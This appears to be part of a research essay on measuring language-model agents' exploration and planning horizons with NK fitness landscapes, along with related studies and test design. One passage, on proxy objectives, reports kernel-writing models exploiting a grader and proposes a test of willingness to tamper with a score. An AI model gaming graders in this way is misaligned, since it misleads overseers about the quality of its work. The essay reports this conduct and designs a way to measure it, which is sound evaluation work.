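The experimenter can still separate exploration from inference. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* does this in mazes by calculating the best return an agent could get from what it has seen. On an NK landscape, the equivalent is to fit the tables to the agent's trials. If the fit identifies a better string than the agent chose, the agent failed to use evidence it had; otherwise, it hadn't collected the right evidence. A simpler check is to give the agent 21 well-chosen results and ask for the best string. This removes exploration, much as Harris and Slivkins did when they gave models a record of past rewards.

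### When every trial pays

In the running-total test, each trial of a poor string lowers the total, so whether exploration is worthwhile depends on how many trials remain. Psychologists use this fact in the horizon task, which *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) describes. Participants first make some instructed choices between two options with uncertain rewards, and then make either one or six free choices. Trying the less familiar option for information can help a participant who has six choices, but not one who has a single choice and can't use what they learn. A player who explores equally in both conditions isn't taking the future into account.

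On an NK landscape with N=10 and K=9, the ideal score at which to stop searching falls as trials run out, from about 0.61 with 23 trials left to 0.56 with six and 0.53 with two. A tester can therefore convert the score at which an agent stops into a number of trials. For example, an agent that settles for 0.56 with 23 trials left is acting as if it had only six.

An agent's beliefs about the scores can produce the same behaviour as a short planning horizon. Suppose an agent plans for all 23 trials but expects scores to vary half as much as they do. It will stop at a score of about 0.555, almost exactly where an agent with a six-trial horizon would stop. The experimenter can reduce this problem by telling the agent how the scores are distributed. At lower K, converting a stopping score into a horizon also becomes difficult, because each trial gives information about similar strings, so the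 ideal stopping rule depends on everything the agent has learned.

### When the agent can see the tables

In the open-table test, the agent knows all the table entries, so it doesn't need to explore or infer anything. It starts on a local peak, and at each move it either stays or changes one choice. After each move it receives the score of its current string, and it aims for the highest total over T moves.

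In the three-choice example, staying at 000 pays 0.6 per move, or 0.6T in total. Crossing to 111 pays 0.367 on the first move, 0.467 on the second and 0.9 on each move after that:

0.367 + 0.467 + 0.9 × (T − 2)

With three moves, crossing yields 1.73 and staying yields 1.80. With four, crossing yields 2.63 and staying yields 2.40, so crossing is better from T=4 onwards. For an agent that has no fixed end point but discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per move, crossing is better if γ is above about 0.63.

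For any valley, let d be the number of moves to the higher string, C the total score given up on the way, and G the gain per move after arriving. Crossing pays if

T > d − 1 + C/G

Here d is 3, C is 0.233 + 0.133 = 0.367, and G is 0.3, so T must be more than 3.22. The valley's break-even horizon is the smallest whole number that satisfies this condition, which is 4.

An experimenter can learn little about an agent's horizon by changing T on this one landscape. An agent that considers only three moves will never cross, however large T is, while an agent that considers ten moves and one that considers fifty will both cross whenever T is at least 4. To find the horizon, the experimenter needs valleys with different break-even horizons. In the three-choice example, they can create these by changing one table entry, the contribution of the pair 11.

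| Contribution of the pair 11 | Score with two ones | Score of 111 | Break-even horizon | Smallest discount factor for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.467 | 0.900 | 4 moves | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.433 | 0.800 | 5 moves | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.400 | 0.700 | 7 moves | 0.83 |
| 0.65 | 0.383 | 0.650 | 12 moves | 0.90 |

Suppose every episode lasts 20 moves, so that crossing is the right choice on all four landscapes. An agent that crosses on the upper two and stays put on the lower two behaves as if it considered five or six moves. It could also be discounting later payoffs at a rate between 0.71 and 0.83. Results from these four landscapes can't distinguish a short horizon from discounting, but the ranking of agents is the same under either explanation.

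The escape depth is 3 on all four landscapes, so it doesn't determine the break-even horizon. Escape depth is the right measure for an agent that maximizes only its final score, because such an agent only has to look far enough ahead to find a higher string. The instructions therefore have to state that the agent is scored on its total over the episode. The test also needs short episodes in which staying at the local optimum gives the higher total. An agent that starts to cross with only two moves left gets 0.83 instead of 1.20, so it is probably heading for the highest peak without taking into account how many moves remain.

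On randomly generated landscapes, the experimenter has to choose the starting peaks, because most peaks are easy to leave. Of the roughly 93 peaks on a landscape with N=10 and K=9, about 75 have an escape depth of 2 and about 12 have an escape depth of 3. The remaining six or so include the best string, which cannot be escaped because no string is higher. If agents climbed from random starting strings, few would reach peaks with valleys deep enough to distinguish a horizon of four from a horizon of ten.

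### Related tests of planning

Experiments on other tasks show that parts of this method work and where it could go wrong. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on answering questions by following links through a network of facts. They made the possible moves and their scores explicit so that uncertainty about the environment couldn't explain failures. Keeping the model the same in each comparison, usually the small Llama 3.1 8B, they tested three ways of choosing links: taking the best-scoring next link, keeping several promising partial routes, and simulating future steps before choosing.

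Accuracy fell as questions required more links, but it fell more slowly with simulation. The two methods that relied on step-by-step scores often chose first links that scored well but didn't help answer the question. When the researchers forced a correct first link, all three methods did equally well, and when they forced a misleading one, all three failed. The choice of first link therefore caused most of the difference between the methods.

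Wang and colleagues define step-by-step reasoning as a greedy rule. Their experiment compares search procedures built around a model. An open-table test would have to measure how far ahead the model looks when it is free to reason as it chooses, which their experiment doesn't do.

*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. GPT-5-Thinking solved 30% of 50 puzzles when it wrote out a whole solution after seeing worked examples of a search procedure. None of the four models solved any puzzles in an apparently easier version, where they received a list of valid moves and chose one move at a time.

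The models in that version saw only the current board, the valid moves and their previous move, so they had to replan at every step and could lose a good plan. An open-table test that asks for one move at a time could underestimate an agent's horizon for the same reason. The experimenter could let the agent keep notes, or compare its single moves with the complete route it proposes at the start.

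The closest precedent for measuring a planning horizon from moves is *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had models play four-in-a-row, a board game in which two players try to line up four pieces. They then extracted every sequence of future moves that 14 models considered in their written reasoning. The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves, compared with the four to six that earlier research had inferred for people.

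They then tested which rule best predicted the moves the models played. For every model with enough data, a rule that evaluated only the position after the next move predicted better than one that used the whole tree. They also deleted parts of the reasoning of three models and let the models choose again. Removing everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the passages about the move's immediate result reduced this to 2.5% to 4.5%, and also restoring the passages about positions deeper in the tree made little further difference.

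A model can write about distant consequences without using them, so an experimenter should estimate the horizon from the model's choices rather than the length or content of its reasoning. The comparison with people is less certain because Chen and colleagues inferred the models' search depth from text, while earlier research inferred people's depth from their moves. Chen and colleagues also point out that shallow search may be sensible if a model's predictions become unreliable further ahead. In an open-table test, the consequences of each move are certain, but the agent may still treat its own arithmetic as unreliable.

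A larger N requires more calculation. There are six routes that make three different changes when N=3, and 720 when N=10. An agent whose horizon seems shorter at N=10 may be just as patient but unable to evaluate that many routes. The experimenter can check this by offering the agent a direct choice between the two sequences of payoffs, either 0.6 on every move or 0.367, then 0.467, then 0.9 on every later move. An agent that picks the second sequence but stays at 000 in the test is willing to wait but has failed to find the route. If it picks the first in a 20-move episode, it either discounts the future heavily or has misunderstood the goal.

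Planning ahead is also a different skill from responding to feedback. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models became steadily less accurate as the number of future steps they had to predict rose from one to three. They were noticeably better at using feedback from earlier steps than at keeping several future steps consistent. An agent could therefore do well in the best-string test, where it gets feedback after every trial, and still do badly in the open-table test.

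### A full test

A full test would run all three versions on the same landscapes, so that an agent's results in one could help explain its results in another. Ten yes-or-no choices are enough, because the experimenter can then score all 1,024 strings and find the best one.

| Setting | Values | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Landscapes | N=10, with new random tables each time | No agent can remember the answer |
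| Ruggedness | K = 0, 1, 2, 4 and 9 | K=0 has no valleys, so failures there have another cause |
| Starting string in the open-table test | Peaks with break-even horizons from 2 to about 15 | Shows where an agent stops being willing to cross |
| Episode length in the open-table test | 20 moves, and a length at which staying is better | Shows whether the agent considers the time left |
| Correlation between proxy and true objective | 1, 0.9 and 0.5 | Shows how much true value the agent gains by raising the proxy |
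| Tools | None, a score calculator, or code | Separates planning from arithmetic and programming |

Raw scores aren't comparable across K, because the gap between a typical peak and the best string widens as K grows. A fairer measure is

(score − average score) / (best score − average score)

where the average and the best are those of the same landscape. A random string then gets 0 on average and the best string gets 1. A typical peak gets 1 at K=0 but only about 0.5 at K=9. In the three-choice example, 000 gets 0.25. The open-table test needs the same kind of scale for totals, with the best possible total from the starting peak as its upper end.

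For comparison, scripted planners would look h moves ahead, for h = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each planner finds the sequence of h moves with the highest total, makes the first move, and then plans again. With N=10, it can calculate the best total from each of the 1,024 strings with one move left, then use those results for two moves left, and so on up to h, without checking every sequence separately. Each additional move requires 11,264 comparisons, since every string has ten possible changes and the option of staying.

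An agent's "equivalent h" is the horizon of the planner whose choices most resemble the agent's. Matching on average scores would be less reliable. In the original three-choice landscape with 20 moves, planners with h of 1, 2 or 3 all get 12.0, and those with any larger h all get 17.0, so comparing only totals would show only whether the horizon was at least 4. Comparing choices across many valleys gives a narrower range.

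Agents make mistakes, so each planner should include a small probability of a random move, fitted to the agent's data. The experimenter must also check that the best-fitting planner fits well, because one planner will always fit better than the others, even if all of them fit badly. For example, an agent that crosses valleys with a break-even horizon of 12 but not those with a break-even horizon of 4 has no meaningful equivalent h.

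The proxy shouldn't change the estimate of the horizon. With the mixed proxy described earlier, the expected true value of any string is r times its proxy score. The loss from crossing and the later gain therefore shrink by the same factor, so on average the break-even horizon is the same for the proxy and the true objective. The experimenter should estimate h from the proxy, which is what the agent sees, and use the true objective to check whether planning further ahead helped. With a proxy designed to backfire at high scores, an agent with a long horizon could do worse by the true objective than one that stayed on its first peak.

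### Baselines, prompts and sample size

The look-ahead planners have almost no settings to tune besides h. The scripted rules in the best-string test have more, and choosing them after seeing the results gives the rules an advantage, as it did for the guessing rule in Karim and Keon's experiment. The experimenter should choose these settings on practice landscapes and then keep them fixed. The agents' prompts should be tuned and fixed in the same way, because comparing a carefully tuned rule with an untested prompt would favor the rule.

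The prompt can change a result substantially. In Schepanowski and Ling's first round of puzzles, GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% with a plain description of the rules, 22% with examples of step-by-step reasoning and 30% with examples of a search procedure. GPT-5 mini started at about the same level, but both kinds of example made it worse, so a ranking of the two models by planning ability would depend on the prompt. An equivalent h is useful only if it varies less between reasonable prompts than between agents.

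The test also needs more landscapes than most of the experiments described so far have used. Suppose one agent crosses a certain kind of valley 80% of the time and another crosses it 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter needs about 80 episodes per agent. With five break-even horizons, that is 400 episodes per agent for each prompt and each value of K. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* used ten runs per environment for open models and five for closed ones, which is enough to detect only large differences.

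Repeated runs on one landscape don't replace additional landscapes. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* reports 1,500 runs for each search rule, 100 on each of 15 landscapes. The repetition makes the averages on those 15 landscapes very precise, but it doesn't show how much results vary from one landscape to another. Giving every agent the same landscapes and starting strings helps because differences in difficulty then cancel out.

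Judging agents by the true objective takes even more data. Suppose the correlation between the proxy and the true objective is 0.5, and two agents' proxy scores differ by half a standard deviation. The expected difference in their true scores is then a quarter of a standard deviation. At K=9, where the two agents' strings are effectively unrelated, detecting that difference would take about 190 landscapes even if the proxy's error were the only source of noise.

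### Agents that can write code

An agent that can run code may not need to plan ahead itself. In the open-table test, it can write the short program that the scripted planners use and apply it to the whole episode, so its equivalent h would be the length of the episode. In the best-string test, it can fit the 21 numbers that determine a landscape with N=10 and K=1, then score all 1,024 strings without using another trial.

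Agents that can model their data statistically don't always do so. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) gave three such agents, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, a Python environment and a noisy task of choosing ingredients for a formulation. They didn't adopt statistical modelling as a strategy.

Agents did more with code in *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.8 searched for the best values of continuous variables. It had a command line but no ready-made optimiser. It first spread its trials widely, then used methods such as improving one variable at a time and fitting curves to nearby results. Occasionally it wrote a complete optimiser.

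The agent also recognised some standard test functions from its results, although the researchers had renamed the variables and moved the best point. They therefore added randomly generated functions, which no model could have seen in training. New NK tables have the same advantage. The paper reports that the wording of the instructions noticeably affected the agent's behaviour, and that the agent tended to keep using the tools in whatever way it had adopted early in a run. The effect of allowing code may therefore differ a good deal between prompts and runs.

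Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO*, tested DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same optimisation problems in two settings. In one, it proposed each trial directly from the history. In the other, it worked in a persistent workspace where it could run code without using up its budget of trials. The workspace raised its score by an average of 30.3% across five kinds of problem. On synthetic functions, the score rose from 0.460 to 0.661, compared with 0.592 for the best conventional optimiser. Code may not explain the whole gain, because the workspace also gave the model structured access to its earlier results.

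Researchers disagree about whether the model should have tools during the test. Schepanowski and Ling exclude code because the results would no longer depend on the model alone. The study of DeepSeek argues for evaluating the whole system, including its tools and the software that runs it. A test without code is better for measuring how far ahead a model plans, but a test of whether an agent will get stuck in practice should include the tools it will have.

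Making the landscape too large for the agent to search with a program isn't a good solution, because the experimenter may no longer know the best string either. If the partners are adjacent, dynamic programming still finds the best string, but the agent can use that method too. It is simpler to run the test with and without code and report both results.

### Whether the result would predict anything else

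An equivalent h of 6 on an NK landscape means little unless it also describes the agent's behaviour elsewhere. First, the same agent should get about the same h with different prompts, different labels for the choices, and N=6, 10 and 14, provided it has a calculator for the scores. If h changes with N even with the calculator, it partly measures how many options the agent can handle.

The more demanding requirement is that h predict results on tasks that don't look like NK landscapes. A good candidate for such a task is the business simulation that Allen and McDonald (2026), in *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, gave to 34 language models. The player runs a battery manufacturer for eight simulated years, setting prices, sales forecasts and research budgets. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales decline from around the fourth year. An emerging technology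 can eventually replace those sales, but only after several years of research spending that lowers profit in the meantime, so a player who invests in it is crossing a valley.

Allen and McDonald disguised the simulation by changing its names and rewriting the introduction, because several models could describe how to win the original. They scored each run on total profit, total revenue and the emerging technology's final-year revenue, weighted equally. For context, they used the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

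Models improved on this measure until early 2025. OpenAI's o3-mini got the highest score, and o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also beat the students' average. Larger models that followed, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored below it. They made high profits but concentrated on the established technology and earned little from the new one. Allen and McDonald call this a bias towards exploiting the core business. (The newest models in the study are from December 2025, so the results may not hold for current ones.)

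A short planning horizon would explain this pattern, but so would several other causes. The standard prompt didn't say what to maximise, so a model that pursued profit may have had a different goal. To test this, the researchers told the models to maximise revenue from the emerging technology while keeping the existing business profitable. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better, so an unclear goal isn't the whole explanation. With the new prompt, o3-mini and similar models invested too much in the emerging technology, lost money and were fired much earlier.

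Firing also complicates the measurement, because it ends a run before a long-term investment can pay off. In an easier mode without firing, GPT-5 and o3 still made high profits and earned little from the emerging technology. But GPT-5.2 came first in that mode, and o3-mini did noticeably worse than in the main test. There, o3-mini had often succeeded by pricing cautiously, which reduced its chance of being fired, while investing very little in the emerging technology. So the model with the highest score in the main test did not necessarily plan furthest ahead.

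The models' beliefs about the emerging technology could also explain their choices. GPT-5 paused research on it "due to long lead times and poor fit with current market requirements". GPT-5 had evidently considered the delay, but we can't tell from this explanation whether it gave later profits too little weight or expected them to arrive too late. The models aren't told in advance what an investment will return, so the simulation leaves the same ambiguity as the running-total test.

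An open-table test could help resolve this. If the models that neglected the emerging technology also had a low equivalent h, a short horizon would be a likely cause. If they crossed deep valleys whenever they could see the tables, the cause would more likely be their goal or their beliefs about the investment. The best result to predict from this test is revenue from the emerging technology in the mode without firing, with a prompt that states the goal. The combined score is less suitable because it rewards several skills. According to the results page *BBB Benchmark*, it also scales each outcome between the worst and best runs, so it depends on which models are compared.

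With 34 models, a correlation between h and that revenue would have to exceed about 0.34 to be distinguishable from zero, and in practice it would have to be higher, because models from the same company tend to behave alike. h should also improve on predictions made from general ability alone. In the simulation, higher scores on GPQA, a difficult science test, were associated with better results among models released up to early 2025 but worse results among newer ones, so a general ability score would predict the newer models' results badly.

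Current models might all cross every valley in a ten-choice open-table test, even without code. They would then all have the same equivalent h, which couldn't predict any differences between them. The experimenter could try valleys with longer break-even horizons. If the models still crossed them all but ended on low peaks when the tables were hidden, the problem would be in exploration or inference.

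## Where NK landscapes differ from deployed tasks

An agent can do badly on an NK landscape and well on a deployed task, or the reverse, because the two differ. Some differences make the landscape harder to search, and others keep the test from revealing problems that appear only in deployment. An experimenter can remove most of these differences by changing the landscape slightly, and can usually still compute the best string.

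### Random tables and useful knowledge

Knowledge of the world doesn't help an agent on an NK landscape, because the tables are random, but it gives the agent a head start on many real tasks. A low NK score therefore doesn't show that an agent will get stuck on work it knows well. An agent with a high score could still get stuck, because knowledge can also mislead. It misled the models that Redko and colleagues tested, which used familiar kernel settings for unusual input sizes.

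The usual defense of NK landscapes is that they remove prior knowledge on purpose. When an agent does well on a familiar task, nobody can tell whether it searched well or remembered the answer. *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms* uses an NK landscape for this reason. The defense is only partly convincing, because an agent that always has useful knowledge may rarely need to search without it. The NK result is most relevant to what an agent does after it runs out of familiar ideas.

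Giving the choices meaningful names would let an experimenter measure how much an agent gains from prior knowledge and how long it relies on that knowledge against the evidence. Suppose the three choices in the small example are a program's settings for caching, batching and parallel execution, and 1 means "on". The agent will probably guess that the program runs fastest with everything on, which is 111, the best string. If the experimenter makes 1 mean "off" instead, the same guess is 000, the lower peak. In a third version, the settings are called A, B and C. The scores, peaks and escape depths are identical in all three versions, so any difference in the results comes from the names. Comparing the first version with the third measures the gain from prior knowledge, and comparing the second with the third measures how long the agent relies on it when it is wrong.

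The same method works on larger landscapes. By swapping the names of the two settings at chosen positions, the experimenter can make any string the model's likely guess, including a peak with a known escape depth. The experimenter should first ask the model for its guess without showing it any scores, because the names may not suggest the intended string. Names can also lead a model to expect interactions, such as between caching and batching, that the random tables will usually not match, so even helpful names help only with the starting point.

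### What counts as a small change

An agent that edits code or text has no fixed unit of change, whereas the unit on an NK landscape is a single choice. Replacing one library with another may alter hundreds of lines and still be one decision. This weakens any conclusion about how locally an agent searches, because the number of peaks depends on which changes count as one step. With N=10 and K=9, a landscape has about 93 peaks if a step changes one position, about 18 if it can change up to two, and about 6 if it can change up to three.

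Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, found a similar dependence in prompts. Llama 3.2, a small open model, had to detect errors in statements, and a second copy of the model graded its answers. Hintze compared two sets of prompts. Prompts in the first set all used the same sentence to tell the model which of ten kinds of error, such as grammar or arithmetic, to pay attention to. The set contained all 1,024 combinations, so it was in effect a landscape of ten yes-or-no choices. An algorithm produced the second set of 1,000 prompts by repeatedly rewriting prompts and favouring versions unlike those it already had.

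Hintze measured the distance between prompts using their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In the first set, the correlation between two prompts' scores fell steadily with distance, which Hintze calls a smooth landscape. In the second set, the correlation was low for the closest prompts, peaked at a distance of about 0.3 and then fell, which Hintze calls rugged. Both sets were for the same task, so the difference came from how the prompts were generated.

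Hintze also simulated someone tinkering with a bad prompt. Each walk started from one of the 50 worst prompts, and each step moved to a random prompt within a maximum distance. Hintze recorded the best accuracy found along the walk. In the first set, steps of up to 0.063 were enough to raise accuracy from 0.458 to 0.61. In the second, accuracy stayed at about 0.086 with small steps and rose to 0.54 only when the maximum step was around 0.4 to 0.5.

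The experiment doesn't support Hintze's conclusion that small changes can't escape the local optima in the second set. The walks moved whether or not the score improved, so they couldn't get stuck on a peak. The walks with small steps stopped because no two prompts in the second set were closer than 0.102, and a walk ended if it had no prompt within reach. A person could have written a new prompt to fill such a gap. "Smooth" also overstates how correlated the scores in the first set are. Their correlations never reach 0.2 on Hintze's graph, while those in the "rugged" set rise above 0.5. Nearly all the prompts in the first set scored close to 0.5, so chance variation in the model's answers may explain much of the difference between their scores.

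Hintze's main conclusion holds despite these problems, since ruggedness clearly depended on which prompts and steps the study counted. An experimenter can deal with this dependence by letting the agent define its own neighbourhood, giving it the same string or program 100 times and recording what it proposes. If none of the 100 proposals is an improvement, the agent's chance of finding one in a single step is probably below 3%, and the string or program is close to a peak for that agent. This method works on both code and NK strings, so the two can be compared directly. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* likewise measured how local a model's search was by the meaning of its candidates, not by counting edits.

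### Rugged landscapes that are easy to climb

NK results don't imply that agents will get stuck on every task with many peaks, as measurements of real proteins show. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2016) measured the four-position landscape of the protein GB1 and traced uphill routes across it. The paper first looked at direct routes, which change each position once, from the natural protein to a better variant that differs at all four. In 29 cases where the better variant was the only peak among the 16 combinations involved, between 1 and 12 of the 24 possible orders for the four changes led uphill all the way.

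Indirect routes were much more common. They can get past a blocked pair, meaning two positions where 11 is better than 00 but 01 and 10 are both worse than 00. If the positions have a third setting, the route 00, 20, 21, 11 may increase fitness at every step. Wu and colleagues found such a bypass for more than 40% of about 20,000 blocked pairs. Fewer than 20% had a bypass that temporarily changed another position instead. When they allowed indirect routes, the share of variants that could reach all 15 peaks fitter than the natural protein rose from 34% to 93%.

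NK tests with yes-or-no choices leave out the more common kind of bypass, so they may exaggerate how easily an agent gets stuck on tasks with many options per choice. A bypass also helps only if the searcher takes it. In simulations by Wu and colleagues, swaps of one temporary setting for another made up 59% of steps when the walk chose among improvements at random, but only 17% when it always took the largest gain.

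Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, measured more than 260,000 variants of a bacterial gene in the presence of an antibiotic. They analysed a connected network of 135,178 variants. Most of its 514 peaks were low, but 76.5% of simulated uphill walks ended on one of the 74 high peaks. The shortest uphill route to a high peak was only slightly longer than the shortest route with every step allowed, averaging 6.65 steps compared with 6.06. One position in the protein was far more important than the rest, and 78% of the walks that reached high peaks began by acquiring one of two amino acids there. In an NK landscape, by contrast, every position's table has the same range of values.

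Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether this result was typical. They counted the top 14% of peaks as high, to match the 74 out of 514, and simulated uphill walks on six measured landscapes. The share of walks that reached a high peak ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. On NK landscapes with nine positions and four settings each, that share fell from 100% at K=0 to 24.8% at K=8, so extra settings alone don't make high peaks easy to reach.

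Li and Zhang also dispute how rugged the bacterial landscape is. Papkou and colleagues had compared its number of peaks to that of an NK landscape with the highest possible K, but Li and Zhang found an error in the calculation. They shuffled the measured values at random, which makes a landscape as rugged as possible. The real landscape had only 8.7% as many peaks as the shuffled one, or 34.6% as many when they shuffled only the variants that still worked. They conclude that the real landscape is about as easy to climb as its moderate ruggedness would predict.

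Peak counts from measured data are uncertain. Wu and colleagues found 30 peaks in GB1 after estimating the values of the 6.6% of variants they couldn't measure well. Li and Zhang left those variants out and counted 182. A variant can look like a peak if all its fitter neighbours are missing from the data.

The Rough Mount Fuji model is a useful second family of test landscapes. It subtracts a fixed amount from a string's score for each position that differs from a chosen reference string, then adds an independent random number. The resulting landscape slopes up toward the reference string overall but can have many peaks. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava and colleagues, reports that in large landscapes even a slight slope makes an uphill route to the reference string very likely, but that blocked pairs cut off long uphill routes on large NK landscapes with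 a small fixed K. An agent that gets stuck on both families has a more general problem than one that gets stuck only on NK landscapes.

The review also proposes describing a landscape by where searches end instead of by its number of peaks. Its measure, navigational ruggedness, is 1 minus the average relative height of the peaks that a given search rule reaches. In the three-choice example, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the lower peak has a height of 0.44. A searcher that picks improvements at random ends there a quarter of the time, which gives a navigational ruggedness of 0.14. The best-neighbour rule ends there half the time, which doubles the ruggedness to 0.28. Experimenters who reported this number for a scripted climber, alongside K, could match NK landscapes to real tasks of similar difficulty.

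### Changes that leave the score the same

Every change alters the score in a standard NK landscape, but many changes in real work have no measurable effect, such as reorganising a file of code without changing which tests pass. In biology, a neutral network is a set of equally good variants connected by single changes. In *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011) computed the folded shapes of all RNA sequences of 12 letters, about 16.8 million, and found 57 shapes, whose sequences formed 645 connected networks. *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces* describes such networks in models of proteins, gene regulation and metabolism too.

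An agent whose score has stopped rising may not be stuck, because neutral changes can take it across a plateau towards a way up. In the three-choice example, suppose the scoring program rounds each contribution to 0 or 1. Then 100 and 110 have the same score, so moving from 100 to 110 gains nothing immediately, but it takes the agent from a point next to the peak at 000 to a point next to the peak at 111.

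Plateaus can also trap a searcher. The review by Srivastava and colleagues describes simulations on Biomorphs, a computer model of developing shapes. After a million steps, 32% of uphill walks were still stuck on a plateau and had not reached a peak.

Two modified NK models add neutral changes, which leave the score the same. The NKP model sets a fraction p of the fitness contributions to zero, and the NKQ model allows the contributions only q different values. Neutrality varies with K differently in the two models. The table gives the probability that a single change is neutral when partners are adjacent on a ring.

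| K | NKQ with two values | NKP with 90% zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 81% |
| 1 | 38% | 66% |
| 4 | 25% | 35% |
| 9 | 18% | 12% |

Neutrality falls as K rises, so an experimenter who changes only K also changes the number of plateaus. Separating the two effects requires adjusting p along with K.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* uses a simpler method, adding dummy choices that never affect the score. With ten real choices and 30 dummies, checking every neighbour takes 40 trials instead of ten. But changing a dummy never makes a new peak reachable, so this version tests whether an agent can ignore irrelevant options, not whether it can use a plateau.

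### Goals and environments that move

An NK landscape stays the same throughout a test, but deployed tasks change as users change their minds, competitors respond and software gets updated. Repeating a string is a waste on a fixed landscape with exact scores, but it can be sensible if the tables change, because old scores become unreliable. Suppose each table entry has a 5% chance of a new random draw after every trial. The correlation between a string's old score and its current one is then 0.95^t after t trials, which drops below 0.5 after 14. An agent that repeats strings as often as the models in the experiment by Karim and Keon might look much better on such a landscape.

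Baumann and Martignoni simulated firms searching NK landscapes that changed at intervals, and language models could be tested the same way. Each change will move the best string, so the experimenter has to recompute it each time and judge the agent by its average score over the whole run. Change can also make search easier. The review by Srivastava and colleagues cites a simulation in which a changing landscape helped gene-exchanging populations leave local peaks.

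Sometimes the agent's own actions cause the change. If a seller lowers its price, a competitor may respond by doing the same, which makes the new price less profitable. Kauffman and Johnsen extended the NK model to such cases in 1991. In their version, usually called NKC, two or more searchers each have their own string and tables. Each position's contribution to a searcher's score depends on K other positions in the same string and C positions in another searcher's string.

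With N=10, K=1 and C=4, a change to one of an agent's own positions replaces, on average, two of its ten contributions, while a change by its partner replaces four. Most of the variation the agent sees is therefore unrelated to its own last change, and an agent that credits every rise to that change will draw wrong conclusions about which changes help.

The idea of being stuck on a local optimum can also stop applying when agents' scores depend on each other's choices. In the smallest case, two agents have one choice each. The first scores well when the choices match, and the second when they differ. The losing agent can always improve its score by switching, which makes the other agent lose. Neither stays on a peak, however greedily it searches, and neither makes lasting progress. Random changes to the fitness tables don't reproduce this pattern. In a 2026 study of small landscapes reported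 in the review, searches by two interacting species ended in the same place more consistently than searches on landscapes that changed for outside reasons.

### A proxy the agent can question or alter

The proxy in an NK test is a second fixed table, so the agent can't tamper with it, ask what it is meant to measure, or persuade anyone that it is wrong. Deployed agents can do all three. An NK test can show how much true value an agent loses by trusting a flawed score, but not whether the agent would exploit a grader, as the kernel-writing models in Gallego's experiments did. The test may also overstate the loss for agents that would have asked what the score was meant to measure.

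The simplest fix is to let the agent use some of its budget to see a string's true value. For example, with the mixed proxy at r=0.5 on landscapes with N=10 and K=9, a string that scores 1.59 on the proxy has an expected true value of 0.79. If the agent finds five such strings, checks them all and submits the best, the expected true value rises to about 1.80. That is more than the 1.62 expected from the string with the highest proxy score, which the agent would have to search the whole landscape to find.

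The number of checks the agent should make depends on the penalty for each one. If the penalty is 0.1 and the agent has to choose the number in advance, it should make five checks, because the fifth adds about 0.12 to the expected result and the sixth only 0.09. If it can see each result before deciding whether to check again, it should stop as soon as it finds a string about 0.7 better than the proxy predicted. The experimenter can compare the agent's behavior with these rules to see whether it trusts the proxy too much or too little. At lower K the calculation is harder, since similar strings have similar errors and the agent can learn something about the others by checking one.

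Questions could work the same way. The agent could spend part of its budget to ask whether a particular choice affects the true objective, or to see one entry from the true objective's tables. To simulate an agent arguing about the measure, the experimenter could let it propose corrections to the proxy and accept only those that bring the proxy closer to the true objective.

Testing for tampering requires adding an action that raises the proxy without changing the true value. If the action looks like any other choice, an agent that sees only the proxy can't know that it is cheating, and choosing the action is just good search. The experimenter therefore has to state in the instructions that the action changes the displayed score but not the result. The test then measures whether the agent is willing to cheat, and the experimenter should report this separately from whether the agent gets stuck.

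### Feedback beyond a single score

An NK searcher receives a single score after each trial, while a programmer gets error messages, a list of failed tests and comments from colleagues, any of which may indicate what to change. An agent that gets stuck with only a score may do better with this kind of feedback, so an NK test probably underestimates agents that are good at using it.

Showing the agent each position's contribution as well as the mean would fix part of this. On a ring with N=10 and K=1, it would then need four trials instead of 21 to work out the whole landscape. Those four are all zeros, all ones, and the two alternating strings, which together contain every joint setting of every neighbouring pair. At K=2, it would need eight trials instead of 41. An agent that still stops on a low peak after these trials has enough data, so it has failed to calculate or plan. A scripted baseline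 must receive the same details, or the comparison will favour the agent.

Comments can be harder for an agent to use than numbers. Suppose an agent at 000, the lower peak of the three-choice landscape, is told that the first choice should be 1. The advice is correct because the best string is 111, but following it lowers the score from 0.600 to 0.367. An agent that immediately switches back has treated the drop as proof that the advice was wrong. The experimenter could vary how often the comments are correct to see how much evidence an agent requires before it rejects a comment.

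### Variants still untested with language models

No published study appears to have given language models any of these variants in full on an NK landscape. Some experiments come close.

| Variant | Closest experiment with language models | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful or misleading names | Karim and Keon's comparison of real and replaced amino-acid letters on GB1 | Names that point to a chosen peak |
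| An overall slope (Rough Mount Fuji) | None | The whole variant |
| Neutral changes | The MaxSatSearch task in *Failing to Explore*, where many changes earn nothing | NKP and NKQ landscapes |
| Changing tables | Bandit tasks with drifting payoffs | Changes on a landscape with interacting choices |
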